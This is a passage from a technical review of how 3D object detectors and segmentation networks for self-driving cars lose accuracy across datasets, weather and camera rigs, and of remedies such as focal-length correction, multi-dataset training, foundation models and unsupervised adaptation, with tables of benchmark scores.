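Waymo also recorded a smaller dataset in Kirkland, Washington State, with rain in 98 percent of the frames. Cars there are about the same size as in Waymo's main dataset, so the Kirkland data can be used to test the effect of weather with car size held constant. In *SPG*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) trained PointPillars, a LiDAR detector that divides the scene into vertical columns, on the main dataset and compared three sets of frames.

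| Test frames | Vehicle 3D AP | Missing points per frame | Points per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dataset | 56.5 | 23,000 | 306 |
| Kirkland, dry | 56.0 | 25,100 | 304 |
| Kirkland, rain | 34.7 | 42,800 | 222 |

Rain changes how surfaces reflect, and many laser pulses return no measurement. A vehicle has 27 percent fewer LiDAR points, with holes in irregular places, and the detection score falls by 21 points. In dry weather, moving to a new city, Kirkland, seems to lower the score by almost nothing, unlike the 7-point gap for vehicles between San Francisco and the suburbs. However, only about 400 of Kirkland's 19,730 frames are dry, roughly as many as two of its recordings contain, so the dry score is weak evidence that location doesn't matter.

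Xu and colleagues did not compare their detectors with one trained on Kirkland data. Eskandar and colleagues did train one, and found that it did no better in the rain than detectors trained on mostly dry scenes from the main dataset, and clearly worse on pedestrians. They conclude that rain is hard for any detector and that transfer isn't the main problem. But Kirkland has only 21,000 labelled pedestrians for training, against about 440,000 in the fifth of the main dataset that they used, so the local model's weak results are unsurprising. Their better evidence is that a PV-RCNN trained on both datasets scored 54.2 on vehicles in Kirkland, while one trained on the main dataset alone scored 55.5. Adding rainy data did not help, at least in this amount.

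### Training on several LiDAR datasets

Training on several datasets might keep a detector from learning just one typical car size and one sensor pattern. Soum-Fontez and colleagues held out each of their four datasets in turn and trained on the other three. They used equal numbers of scans from each, about a million in total, the same number as when training on a single dataset. They sorted all labels into five broad classes: small, medium and large vehicles, two-wheelers and pedestrians. Waymo has a single vehicle class, so they split it into three by volume. The scores are mAP for CenterPoint.

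| Held-out target | Average single source | Best single source | Three sources | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 29.9 | 43.0 (ONCE) | 41.8 | 47.4 |
| ONCE | 16.5 | 28.8 (Waymo) | 38.2 | 60.2 |
| nuScenes | 4.9 | 7.2 (Waymo) | 11.0 | 18.4 |
| Waymo | 5.6 | 13.0 (ONCE) | 6.4 | 40.2 |

Training on three sources beats the average single source in all four cases, which matters when nobody knows in advance which source will suit a new place. It beats the best single source in only two cases, and on Waymo's data it reaches half the best single source's score. Even the best results remain far behind a model trained on local data for ONCE and Waymo. For small vehicles in KITTI, training on the mixture scored 35.2, between 55.5 for ONCE alone and 11.6 for Waymo alone, so mixing appears to average the size bias instead of removing it.

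CenterPoint's rise to 38.2 on ONCE came from cutting labelled objects out of one dataset and pasting them into scenes from another, so that a car recorded by one sensor appears on a street recorded by a different one. Without pasting, training on equal numbers of scans from the three datasets gave a score of 28.6, practically the same as training on Waymo alone. With three and a half times as much training and still no pasting, the mixture reached 32.0 and Waymo alone 29.8.

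In 2025, Malić and colleagues improved on these held-out results by over 17 points on Waymo's data, 12 on KITTI and 5 on ONCE, by training on several datasets and using their local description of surfaces. However, *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports that a detector trained on several datasets together does worse on those datasets than detectors trained on each one individually.

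## What happens when the cameras are mounted differently?

A camera-only detector can lose nearly all its accuracy on a vehicle whose cameras have a different focal length or mounting height from those that recorded its training data. Unlike a LiDAR detector, it has to estimate distance from the image, and how it learns to do so depends on the cameras used in training.

### From several images to one map

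Philion and Fidler (2020), in *Lift, Splat, Shoot*, introduced a recipe that many multi-camera detectors still follow. In the "lift" step, a network looks at each pixel of a reduced image and considers a fixed set of depths, from 4 to 45 metres in steps of one metre. It predicts a probability α_d for each depth d, and a list of numbers c that describes what the pixel shows. It then places a scaled copy of c at every depth along the line of sight:

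c_d = α_d × c

If the network assigns a high probability to the pixel showing something 20 metres away, it places nearly all of c at that point. If it assigns similar probabilities to many distances, it spreads c along the line.

The "splat" step converts these points into positions around the car using each camera's intrinsic parameters, chiefly the focal length, and its extrinsic parameters, which give its position and direction. The software then adds up the features in each half-metre square of ground, and a second network processes the resulting bird's-eye view.

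The splat step is exact geometry, so the weak point is the depth that the network predicts. In *BEVDepth*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2022) measured how much accuracy depends on that depth. A basic detector of this kind scored 28.2 mAP on nuScenes, 24.5 when fixed random probabilities replaced its learned depth probabilities, and 47.0 when it was given true depths from LiDAR. Their own detector, BEVDepth, learns depth from LiDAR during training and takes the calibration as an extra input, which they expected to make it robust to different cameras.

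### Why the depth goes wrong

One cue to distance is apparent size. An object of height H at depth Z appears h pixels high, where f is the focal length in pixels:

h = f × H ÷ Z

*CoIn3D* (Kuang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lists focal lengths of 1,250 pixels for most nuScenes cameras and 2,050 for Waymo's. When a detector shrinks the images to a width of 704 pixels, these become 550 and 752. A car 1.5 metres high and 30 metres away is then 27.5 pixels tall in a nuScenes image and 37.6 in a Waymo image. A network that learned from nuScenes to judge distance by size alone would put the Waymo car at 550 × 1.5 ÷ 37.6 = 21.9 metres, 8 metres too close. The nuScenes scoring rule allows an error of at most 4 metres, so the network would miss every Waymo car more than about 15 metres away.

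A change in mounting height distorts a second cue, the point where the wheels meet the road. On a flat road, that point lies f × camera height ÷ Z pixels below the horizon. The front camera is 1.5 metres above the ground in nuScenes and 2.1 metres in Waymo's data. Calculated with the nuScenes values, the wheels of the same car would seem to be about 16 metres away.

Real detectors combine several cues, and BEVDepth also receives the calibration, so their errors may be smaller than this. But all the nuScenes cars carry the same camera rig, with only two focal lengths, so a network trained on this data has little chance to learn how its depth estimates should change with the calibration.

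### From nuScenes to Waymo and back

The table shows BEVDepth's mAP on another dataset, alone and with three corrections: DG-BEV (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Domain Generalization for Multi-view 3D Object Detection in Bird-Eye-View*), UDGA-BEV (2024) and CoIn3D. Scores are out of 100 and cover vehicles within 50 metres, under the nuScenes matching rule.

| Trained on → tested on | Direct transfer | DG-BEV | UDGA-BEV | CoIn3D | Local model |
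|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes → Waymo | 4.0 | 29.7 | 34.9 | 38.1 | 55.2 |
| Waymo → nuScenes | 3.2 | 30.3 | 32.6 | 34.9 | 47.5 |
| nuScenes → Lyft | 11.2 | 28.7 | 32.4 | 37.5 | 60.2 |
| Lyft → nuScenes | 10.2 | 26.8 | 28.1 | 30.3 | 40.1 |

The direct-transfer scores come from the 2023 paper, and Kuang and colleagues reuse them. The last local score, 40.1, also comes from that paper and covers only cars, like the rest of its row. CoIn3D's table lists 47.5 instead, apparently the score for all vehicle types.

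Models transferred directly between nuScenes and Waymo keep almost none of their accuracy. Transfers involving Lyft do a little better. Wang, Zhao and colleagues attribute this to similar cameras, which is only partly true because Lyft used two fleets with different focal lengths. For images 704 pixels wide, one fleet's focal length is 506 pixels and the other's is 403. The second differs from the nuScenes focal length by about as much as Waymo's does, but in the opposite direction.

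Kuang and colleagues found the same failure in BEVFormer and PETR, which build their 3D view differently from BEVDepth. The two detectors scored 5.4 and 4.8 when moved from nuScenes to Waymo.

### Correcting for the camera

DG-BEV uses the size formula, Z ÷ f = H ÷ h. An object that appears the same size in images from two different cameras has the same ratio of depth to focal length in both. The network therefore predicts that ratio, up to a constant, and the software multiplies it by the actual focal length to get the depth. For models trained on nuScenes and tested on Waymo, this change alone raised the score from 4.0 to 27.2, closing 45 percent of the gap to the local model. Randomly tilting and turning the training images to imitate other mounting angles added 2.5 points.

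Wang, Zhao and colleagues also tried a standard form of domain adaptation, which uses unlabelled target images to make the features of the two datasets indistinguishable. The adaptation lowered the score from 4.0 to 0.4 without the focal-length correction, and from 27.2 to 5.4 with it. They suggest that it pushes the network to remove every difference between the datasets, including those unrelated to where objects are.

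CoIn3D corrects for more of the geometry. It divides the image features by the square of the focal length, because an object's area in pixels grows with that square. For each pixel, it also gives the network the distance at which flat ground would be, how fast that distance grows from one row to the next, and the exact line of sight. For training, Kuang and colleagues use LiDAR and camera images to rebuild each scene as coloured 3D points, then render it through randomly placed virtual cameras.

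CoIn3D's two parts work better together than alone. From nuScenes to Waymo, it scored 4.1 with only the rendered images, 21.5 with only the camera maps, and 38.1 with both. With the rendered images and only the focal-length map, it scored 33.2. The virtual cameras were 1.5 to 2.2 metres high, with focal lengths 0.7 to 1.4 times the original. Waymo's cameras, at 2.1 metres and 1.37 times, fall just inside both ranges, so the result doesn't show how well CoIn3D works on rigs outside them.

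Another approach changes the images instead of the network. *UniDrive* (2024) projects every camera's image onto a shared set of virtual cameras, and reports minimal accuracy loss between rigs in simulation. In the comparison by Kuang and colleagues on real data, it reached only 14.4 from nuScenes to Waymo and 26.4 from nuScenes to Lyft. They attribute this to the warping, which distorts the scene's shape.

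### The same scenes through different cameras

For *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the rig by recording the same simulated drives with two sets of six cameras. One set is positioned as on an SUV, and the other as on a subcompact car, with the cameras closer together and 50 centimetres lower. The lenses are identical, so correcting for focal length could not help.

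The table gives mAP on the subcompact's images. For the last column, a 3D model of each scene was trained on the SUV images and used to render new training images from the subcompact's camera positions.

| Detector | Local model | Trained on SUV images | Trained on re-rendered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | 61.1 | 50.8 | 52.1 |
| BEVFormer-S (single frame) | 56.6 | 48.8 | 50.6 |
| BEVDet | 41.9 | 29.4 | 29.5 |
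| DETR3D | 46.1 | 29.7 | 43.1 |
| PETR | 43.6 | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| StreamPETR | 52.7 | 17.3 | 44.8 |

Moving the cameras half a metre lowers BEVFormer's score by 10.3 points and StreamPETR's by 35.4. BEVFormer starts from fixed positions on the map and uses the camera calibration to look up the matching pixels in each image. PETR and StreamPETR start from a set of candidate objects and adjust their positions step by step. Embacher and colleagues suspect that these adjustments become fitted to one camera layout. BEVFormer seems robust only to changes in mounting position, since it scored just 5.4 when trained on nuScenes and tested on Waymo, where the focal length also differs.

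Re-rendering cuts the average gap to the local model from 18.5 points to 7.8. It helps most where the loss was largest and does almost nothing for BEVDet.

In *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) extended the idea from two rigs to fourteen. They recorded traffic in the CARLA driving simulator and replayed it identically for every rig, producing 115 scenes of 30 seconds and 724,500 images. Nine rigs are distinct designs for SUVs, sports cars, a fire engine and a heavy goods vehicle, with 4 to 10 cameras each. The other five each change one thing about the first rig: camera directions, positions, field of view, or the number of cameras (fewer or more).

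They trained BEVDet, BEVFusion (with cameras only), Fast-BEV and PETR on one rig at a time and tested them on the others. Their measure of loss from rig R_i to rig R_j is

ΔmAP_rel(R_i → R_j) = [mAP(R_i → R_i) − mAP(R_i → R_j)] ÷ mAP(R_i → R_i)

The relative generalization gap is the drop in score on the target camera rig as a share of the in-distribution score, so it rises when the target rig has poor coverage as well as when the model generalizes poorly.

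Changing the field of view did the most damage, and BEVDet, BEVFusion and PETR lost almost all their accuracy. This is unsurprising given the size formula. All images are 1,280 pixels wide, so widening the view from 65 to 90 degrees shortens the focal length from about 1,005 pixels to 640, and a car 30 metres away looks as small as one at 47 metres did before.

### Measuring the distance between two rigs

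Bader and colleagues also asked whether calibration data alone can show which transfers will be hard. Their Rig Contrastive Distance (RigCD) first assigns a cost to pairing camera i of one rig with camera j of the other:

C_ij = λ_t × (distance between them) + λ_r × (angle between their directions) + λ_f × (difference in field of view)

An algorithm then pairs the cameras so that the total cost is as low as possible. The final distance combines the average cost of the pairs with a penalty for unequal numbers of cameras, N_A and N_B:

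RigCD = α × (average cost) + (1 − α) × |N_A − N_B| ÷ max(N_A, N_B)

For each detector, they fitted the weights to the losses measured among the first rig and its five variants. They then tested whether RigCD correctly ranked transfers between the other rigs by difficulty. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means a perfect order and 0 means no relation.

| Detector | In-distribution mAP | RigCD, full | Without field of view | Without position | Weights fitted to all four detectors |
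|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 16.3 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| BEVDet | 15.5 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| PETR | 14.9 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Fast-BEV | 9.0 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

RigCD ranks the transfers well for three of the four detectors. Fast-BEV appears to be the exception, but the weights fitted for it are all exactly 1.0, which suggests the fitting never moved from its starting values. Fast-BEV's correlation rises to 0.59 when the weights are fitted to all four detectors together.

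Bader and colleagues conclude that camera position matters most because it has the largest weight, but this inference is weak because the weights multiply quantities in different units. Leaving out one term at a time is a better test, and it suggests that field of view matters most for BEVDet and BEVFusion, while position matters most for PETR.

The in-distribution scores of Bader and colleagues are very low, between 9.0 and 16.3, while BEVDet and PETR score between 42 and 47 in the simulated scenes of Embacher and colleagues. Bader and colleagues had only 80 scenes for training and validation, against 850 for Embacher and colleagues, and their nine classes include traffic lights and signs. A detector that finds so little may rely on different cues from one good enough to use in a vehicle, and a few points of noise are a large percentage of a score of 15. The percentages therefore can't be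 used to predict results for real cars, although the order of difficulty is probably more reliable. The simulated cameras also have no lens distortion and no differences in colour or noise.

Mixing rigs in training helped only somewhat. A BEVFusion detector trained on a blend of six rigs, using no more images than a single-rig detector, scored 38, 71 and 48 percent below the local models on three unseen rigs. That was better than the average single-rig detector but not better than the best one.

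### Adding a sensor that measures distance

If bad depth is the main problem, a sensor that measures distance should help. *BEVal* (Diaz-Zapata, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides a test on a related task, in which a network marks which half-metre squares of the bird's-eye view contain vehicles. It compares three models on nuScenes and Woven Planet, the later name of the Lyft dataset. LSS, the Philion and Fidler model, uses only cameras. LAPT uses LiDAR distances to place image features on the map. LAPT-PP adds a second network that learns from the shape of the point cloud. The scores are IoU for vehicles.

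| Model | nuScenes: local model | nuScenes: trained on Woven Planet | Woven Planet: local model | Woven Planet: trained on nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSS | 33.0 | 10.5 | 27.1 | 22.6 |
| LAPT | 47.0 | 22.3 | 58.0 | 37.2 |
| LAPT-PP | 53.1 | 10.5 | 71.4 | 14.1 |

LAPT-PP is the best model on the dataset it was trained on but no better than the camera-only model on the other. LAPT has the highest transferred score in both directions even though it also uses LiDAR, which complicates Diaz-Zapata and colleagues' conclusion that models relying on images generalize better than those relying on LiDAR. Measured distance seems to transfer, unlike learned patterns in the point cloud. Diaz-Zapata and colleagues had already thinned the Woven Planet scans to match the nuScenes density, so other differences between LiDAR sensors, such as beam angles, may be why the patterns failed to transfer.

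The models also scored 35 to 61 percent lower on road surface than local models, which were trained on the dataset used for testing. Part of that gap may come from the labels, since nuScenes takes its road labels from a digital map and Woven Planet's come from colour-filtering a picture of a map. Models trained on both datasets roughly matched the local models for vehicles on each.

Radar also measures distance. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Sensor Feature Variations for Generalizable 3D Perception*, transferred three radar-camera detectors between the View-of-Delft and TJ4DRadSet datasets in both directions. The transferred detectors scored 22.0 to 32.7, while detectors trained on the target dataset scored 35.5 to 54.4, a loss of 35 to 40 percent. That is far less than the 93 percent BEVDepth lost from nuScenes to Waymo, but without a camera-only detector tested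 on the same two datasets, it is unclear how much of the difference is due to radar.

The remedy varies the brightness, contrast and texture of the training images but not their geometry. It added 4.4 to 5.6 points, closing between a quarter and two fifths of the gap. With ordinary training plus 30 percent of the target's labelled data, the detector RaCFormer scored 32.2 on TJ4DRadSet, still 8 points below the local model.

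### How much of the loss comes from the rig?

Kuang and colleagues came closest to answering this with real data. They rebuilt nuScenes scenes in 3D and rendered them twice, once through the nuScenes cameras and once through cameras arranged like Waymo's, so the streets, vehicles and labels stayed the same. When tested on the Waymo-style images, a detector trained on Waymo-style images scored 43.6, while one trained on nuScenes-style images scored 12.6. CoIn3D raised the score of the detector trained on nuScenes-style images to 40.1.

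Changing the rig alone therefore lowered accuracy by 31.0 points, while moving to the real Waymo dataset lowered it by 51.2, which puts the rig's share of the loss at about three fifths. The losses that remain after correction with CoIn3D give a second estimate. They are 3.5 points on the re-rendered scenes and 17.1 on the real Waymo data, so about 14 of the 51 points seem to come from streets, image quality and labelling. The rig would then account for nearly three quarters of the loss.

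Neither figure is precise, because the causes overlap. A detector that already misplaces most vehicles can lose little more accuracy on unfamiliar streets. The share of the loss caused by the camera rig also depends on the pair of datasets. When models trained on nuScenes are tested on Lyft, CoIn3D recovers 26 of the 49 points lost. If the method works by correcting geometry, as intended, the rig accounts for at least about half of that loss.

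After CoIn3D corrects for camera geometry, a detector moved from nuScenes to Waymo still scores 31 percent below the local model. Sun and colleagues moved LiDAR detectors between San Francisco and the suburbs with the same sensors, and these scored 14 to 17 percent below the local models on vehicles. The two studies used different sensors and scoring rules, but the comparison suggests that new streets alone would not explain all of CoIn3D's remaining loss.

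## Do broader training data, pretraining and adaptation close the gap?

Corrections for camera geometry or car size each fix one known difference between two datasets. No formula corrects for many other differences, such as light, weather, paving and building styles. Researchers use four general remedies for these, which differ in what they require from the new place.

| Remedy | Needed from the target | What the developer does |
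|---|---|---|
| More varied source data | Nothing | Adds images from other places, hours or a simulator |
| Domain generalization | Nothing | Trains so that the network relies less on the look of the source |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Unlabelled images | Trains the network on its own predictions for them |
| Fine-tuning | A few labelled images | Continues ordinary training on them |

A developer can combine any of these methods with a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data. Most of the evidence comes from camera segmentation, where research groups use the same test sets. For LiDAR detectors, adapting them using average car sizes or ten labelled scenes from the new domain was enough to recover much of the loss.

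### More varied training data

Lambert and colleagues got their best scores on unfamiliar roads by training on seven datasets at once, but real labelled images are expensive. To get variety more cheaply, Sun, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *SHIFT*, generated 2.5 million labelled frames in the CARLA simulator, with rain, fog, cloud and darkness at many strengths, and mixed some of them into training on real images. A segmentation network trained only on BDD100K's clear daytime images scored 46.0 mIoU on such images and an average of 37.4 in BDD100K's other conditions. Adding 12,000 simulated frames raised these scores to 51.2 and 39.8.

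The clear-day score rose by 5.2 points and the other by only 2.4, so the drop widened from 8.7 points to 11.4. One would expect the drop to narrow, because the simulated frames contained the conditions that the real ones lacked. The simulated frames may have helped mostly as general extra training data.

Adding more simulated frames did not always improve accuracy, either. Both segmentation scores were slightly lower with 24,000 simulated frames than with 12,000. A Faster R-CNN detector scored 26.5 AP in the other conditions with no simulated frames, 27.4 with 5,000 and 25.4 with 10,000.

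The content of simulated images matters more than their number. In *All for One, and One for All*, Gómez, Silva and colleagues (2023) trained SegFormer separately on three synthetic datasets and tested it on Cityscapes. It scored 47.8 after training on 24,966 images from GTA5, captured from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, and 54.3 with 25,000 images from Synscapes, whose makers modelled it on Cityscapes. It scored 63.3 with only 7,539 images from the group's own UrbanSyn, which imitates no particular real dataset. Trucks and buses account for just over half of UrbanSyn's lead over Synscapes. The IoU for buses was 65.3 with UrbanSyn and 18.7 with Synscapes.

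Extra labels on the source images can help too. In simulation, Sun, Segu and colleagues trained a segmentation network on clear daytime frames and tested it in six other conditions, where it averaged 24.9. Also training it to outline individual objects raised that average to 45.1, while the clear-day score rose only from 69.1 to 74.8. They suspect that features useful for both tasks are more general. The better network still scored about 40 percent lower outside clear daylight, and they did not repeat this test on real images.

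### Changing the style, keeping the street

Domain generalization tries to get more out of the source images. One family of methods randomizes their style. Each layer of a segmentation network turns the image into a stack of maps, called channels, that respond to different patterns. The mean and spread of a channel's values depend largely on colour, contrast and texture, while the arrangement of high and low values shows where things are. Adaptive instance normalization replaces the mean and spread and leaves the arrangement alone. If x is a channel computed from a training image and s is the same channel computed from a style image, the new channel is

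x′ = σ(s) × (x − μ(x)) ÷ σ(x) + μ(s)

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. A sunny street can thus take on the statistics of a dusk photograph, or even of a painting, while its labels stay valid. Many methods also penalize the network when its prediction for the restyled image differs from its prediction for the original.

A second family of methods, feature whitening, targets the covariance between channels, meaning the extent to which two channels rise and fall together, because it also carries style. Whitening adds a training penalty that pushes these covariances towards zero. Penalizing all of them also destroys information that the network needs to tell classes apart, so a selective version compares the covariances of each training image with those of a colour-distorted copy and penalizes only the ones that changed most.

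*Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (Schwonberg and Gottschalk, 2025) collects the published results of more than 40 generalization methods. Nearly all research groups trained on GTA5 and tested on Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary Vistas. Among the methods that use ResNet-101, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, the best averages 48.0 mIoU over the three real datasets. The best from early 2023 averaged 47.1, so progress with this network had nearly stopped.

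*A Study on Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation* (Schwonberg, Werner and colleagues, 2024) provides reference points for these scores. Its ResNet-101 scored 36.0 on Cityscapes after training on GTA5 with no special method, and 72.8 after training on Cityscapes itself. CSDS, the method with the best average, scored 48.5 on Cityscapes, closing about a third of that gap.

### Starting from a foundation model

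Replacing the network helped far more. For each network, the table gives the mIoU of the GTA5-trained method with the highest average over the three real datasets. MiT-B5 is a transformer pretrained on ImageNet. EVA02-L is a larger transformer whose pretraining included matching web images with their captions, as in CLIP. DINOv2 is a family of transformers pretrained on web images without labels.

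| Network | Plain training, on Cityscapes | Best method, on Cityscapes | Local model, on Cityscapes | Best method, average of three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 36.0 | 48.5 (CSDS) | 72.8 | 48.0 |
| MiT-B5 | 47.6 | 62.0 (DIDEX) | 78.1 | 59.7 |
| EVA02-L | 60.5 | 68.9 (tqdm) | 81.4 | 66.1 |
| DINOv2, large | not given | 71.8 (SoRA) | 85.0 | 68.3 |

The method scores come from Schwonberg and Gottschalk, who report a peak of 57.8 for MiT-B5 in their text but list DIDEX at 59.7 in their table. The plain and local scores come from Schwonberg, Werner and colleagues, except for the 85.0. *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?* (Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman, 2025) reports that score. The groups used different output layers and image sizes, so gaps of a point or two are not meaningful here.

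The gap between the best method and the local model shrinks from 24 points with ResNet-101 to about 13 with the two foundation models. EVA02-L trained without any generalization method beats the best ResNet-101 method by 12 points.

Methods built on foundation models mostly aim to preserve what the network learned in pretraining. Rein, one of the first, freezes all the pretrained weights and uses the source images to train only the output layers and small parts inserted between the frozen layers. After each frozen layer, it compares the features of every image patch with a short list of learned vectors. It uses the similarities to combine those vectors into a correction, runs the result through a small network, and passes the adjusted features to the next frozen layer. SoRA splits each weight matrix into components ordered by size. It freezes the large ones, which its developers found to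 carry general knowledge, and trains only the small ones.

Freezing the pretrained weights may matter less than the pretraining itself. VLTSeg trains every weight of EVA02-L on GTA5 and averages 63.2, close to the 64.3 that Rein averages with a frozen DINOv2. Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman compared results for DINOv2 trained on three synthetic datasets together, and an ordinarily trained network scored 79.7 on Cityscapes, while Rein scored 78.4.

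### From one real dataset to another

Results from training on GTA5 overstate the problem for a developer who already has real labelled images. The table below shows transfer from Cityscapes, again with no training on the targets, and includes two recent methods. *Exploiting Domain Properties in Language-Driven Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (Jeon, Hong and Byun, 2025) introduced DPMFormer, which uses CLIP's text encoder to describe each class. A small extra network infers the conditions from the input image and adjusts that description, so that "car" becomes something closer to "car at night". *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (Bai, Zhuge and colleagues, 2026) introduced SIFR, which runs a frozen CLIP and a frozen DINOv2 side by side, splits their features into spatial frequencies and learns to weaken the frequencies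 that vary with appearance.

| Method | Pretrained network | BDD100K | Mapillary Vistas |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAW (2022) | ResNet, ImageNet | 53.0 | 59.8 |
| HGFormer (2023) | Transformer, ImageNet | 53.4 | 66.9 |
| DPMFormer (2025) | ViT-B, CLIP | 54.8 | 67.7 |
| DPMFormer (2025) | EVA02-L | 64.2 | 76.7 |
| SIFR (2026) | CLIP and DINOv2 | 67.6 | 78.5 |

SIFR, trained only on Cityscapes, now scores higher on BDD100K than the HRNet that Lambert and colleagues trained on BDD100K in 2021, which reached 63.4. The gap may remain, because a foundation model trained on BDD100K would also score higher than HRNet did, and Bai and colleagues don't report results for one. DINOv2 reaches about 85 when trained and tested on Cityscapes, so the drop to BDD100K is probably around 17 points, roughly half of HRNet's drop.

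Most of the gain came with the pretrained networks. The same system scored 65.6 on BDD100K and 76.2 on Mapillary Vistas without its two frequency modules, which added 2.0 and 2.3 points. DPMFormer's advantage over its predecessor, tqdm, also depended on the pretrained network. It averaged 3.1 points with the smaller ViT-B, but the two models tied at 70.44 with EVA02-L.

Even SIFR's small margin is slightly overstated. Bai and colleagues chose the best of four settings for the number of learned vectors in one module by their scores on BDD100K and Mapillary Vistas, which a developer with no labels from the target could not have done. The four averages ranged from 72.0 to 73.0, while SIFR's lead over the next best method is 1.1 points.

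Progress with training on game images also seems to have slowed again. SIFR averages 68.6 when trained on GTA5, against SoRA's 68.3 in the 2025 comparison.

Foundation models help most at night, but night remains harder than day. On ACDC's adverse images, RobustNet, a 2021 whitening method trained on Cityscapes, scores 24.3 at night and 64.3 in fog, while SIFR scores 57.9 and 83.7.

### What the pretrained network has already met

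Some of these numbers are open to doubt because DINOv2's developers chose its pretraining images partly by searching the web for pictures that resemble those in existing datasets. Schwonberg, Werner and colleagues point out that Cityscapes was one of those datasets, so a DINOv2 model tested on it has trained, without labels, on images selected for resembling the test images. They used EVA02-L instead to avoid this.

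Rein's results allow a rough check of whether the selection of pretraining images gave DINOv2 a large advantage, because Jeon and colleagues list Rein with both DINOv2 and EVA02-L. Such an advantage should show up mainly on Cityscapes. When both are trained on GTA5, the DINOv2 version beats the EVA02-L version by 1.1 points on Cityscapes and 1.2 on Mapillary Vistas, and is practically level on BDD100K, so its lead isn't concentrated on Cityscapes. The check can't detect a broader kind of overlap, because web collections contain many street photographs and EVA02-L's pretraining data may also include many from the test countries.

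Schwonberg and Gottschalk raise a related objection to older methods that use real photographs for style transfer while claiming to train on synthetic images alone. They consider this reasonable in practice but say it makes comparisons unfair and sidesteps the benchmark's problem. The same argument applies with more force to foundation models, whose pretraining involved vastly more real images. Their scores from GTA5 to real streets measure how much a network pretrained on photographs retains after learning 19 classes from game images, rather than how well a network trained on a game handles photographs.

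This hardly matters to a company, which can use any pretraining it likes, but it does matter for predicting performance in places that people rarely photograph. Web data helps less there, and the usual three test sets don't represent those places well.

Network size is another confounder, because large transformers replaced smaller networks at the same time as web-scale pretraining replaced ImageNet. *Exploring the Benefits of Vision Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Englert, Piva et al., 2024) controlled for size. A foundation model of the same size as the previous best adaptation system's network added 1.2 mIoU on the target domain and 6.1 on data from neither the source nor the target domain. A foundation model with 3.6 times as many parameters added 3.1 and 10.3. So pretraining helps by itself, chiefly on unfamiliar data, and size adds to it. A vehicle's computer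 may not have room for the larger network, though. In the Cityscapes table above, the smaller DPMFormer beats the ResNet method by 7.9 points on Mapillary Vistas but only 1.9 on BDD100K.

### Learning from unlabelled images

A company can usually record images of a new city long before anyone labels them. Unsupervised domain adaptation uses these unlabelled images, most often through self-training. In its simplest form, a developer trains a network on the labelled source data, uses it to label the target images, and trains a new network on both sets. The new network also learns the first one's labelling mistakes.

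Newer systems, as Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman describe them, keep two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. At each step the teacher processes a target image and assigns every pixel its most probable class, the pseudo-label. The system then calculates q, the share of pixels for which the teacher's confidence exceeds a threshold. The student trains on source images with their true labels and on target images with the pseudo-labels, and q scales down the second part when the teacher is unsure:

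loss = source loss + q × λ × target loss

where λ is a fixed weight. Finally, the teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's:

θ_teacher ← α × θ_teacher + (1 − α) × θ_student

With α close to 1, the teacher averages over many past students, which makes its labels steadier. One successful system, MIC, also hides parts of the target image, so the student must infer them from their surroundings.

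Adaptation closes most of the gap from GTA5 to Cityscapes. MiT-B5 scores 47.6 mIoU with plain training on GTA5 and 75.9 with MIC, close to the 78.1 of a model trained on Cityscapes. MIC used larger image crops than that model, so the comparison somewhat favors MIC.

Adaptation can also improve accuracy on domains other than its target. In *Empirical Generalization Study* (2023), Piva, de Geus and Dubbelman trained networks on labelled Cityscapes images, plus unlabelled images from BDD100K and Mapillary Vistas, and tested them on WildDash, IDD and KITTI, none of which were used in training. The adaptation method ProDA averaged 56.1, while the generalization methods WildNet and RobustNet reached 52.1 and 50.8 even with a better output network. When the labelled source was the more varied Mapillary Vistas, both generalization methods did worse than plain training, but ProDA still improved 17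 of the 19 classes.

Foundation models have since reduced that advantage. Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman compared an adaptation system built on DINOv2 with training the same network only on the source data. Adaptation added 8 points when the source was weaker synthetic data, 2 when it was stronger synthetic data, and nothing when it was varied real data. They conclude that adaptation is now mainly useful for moving from synthetic to real images, as a safeguard in case the synthetic data lacks something important.

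### When adaptation lowers the score

Researchers usually test adaptation on GTA5 to Cityscapes, where there is a lot to gain. Schwonberg, Werner and colleagues also tested it on a change of weather and light alone. They trained on ACDC's clear daytime images, adapted to unlabelled images from one adverse condition at a time, and scored each network on that condition. AdaptSegNet and ADVENT are older methods that train a second network to distinguish source from target and train the segmentation network to make them harder to distinguish. DACS pastes pieces of source images into target images before self-training. DAFormer combines self-training with a penalty that keeps the features close to those of a network trained on ImageNet.

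| Network | Adaptation | GTA5 → Cityscapes | ACDC clear → adverse, average | ACDC clear → night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiT-B5 | None | 47.6 | 58.1 | 36.4 |
| MiT-B5 | DAFormer | 67.6 | 61.1 | 47.1 |
| MiT-B5 | MIC | 75.9 | 68.4 | 53.5 |
| EVA02-L | None | 60.5 | 72.5 | 59.0 |
| EVA02-L | AdaptSegNet | 59.5 | 71.5 | 54.7 |
| EVA02-L | ADVENT | 59.2 | 70.1 | 54.0 |
| EVA02-L | DACS | 70.3 | 73.4 | 57.6 |
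| EVA02-L | DAFormer | 68.0 | 69.2 | 53.9 |

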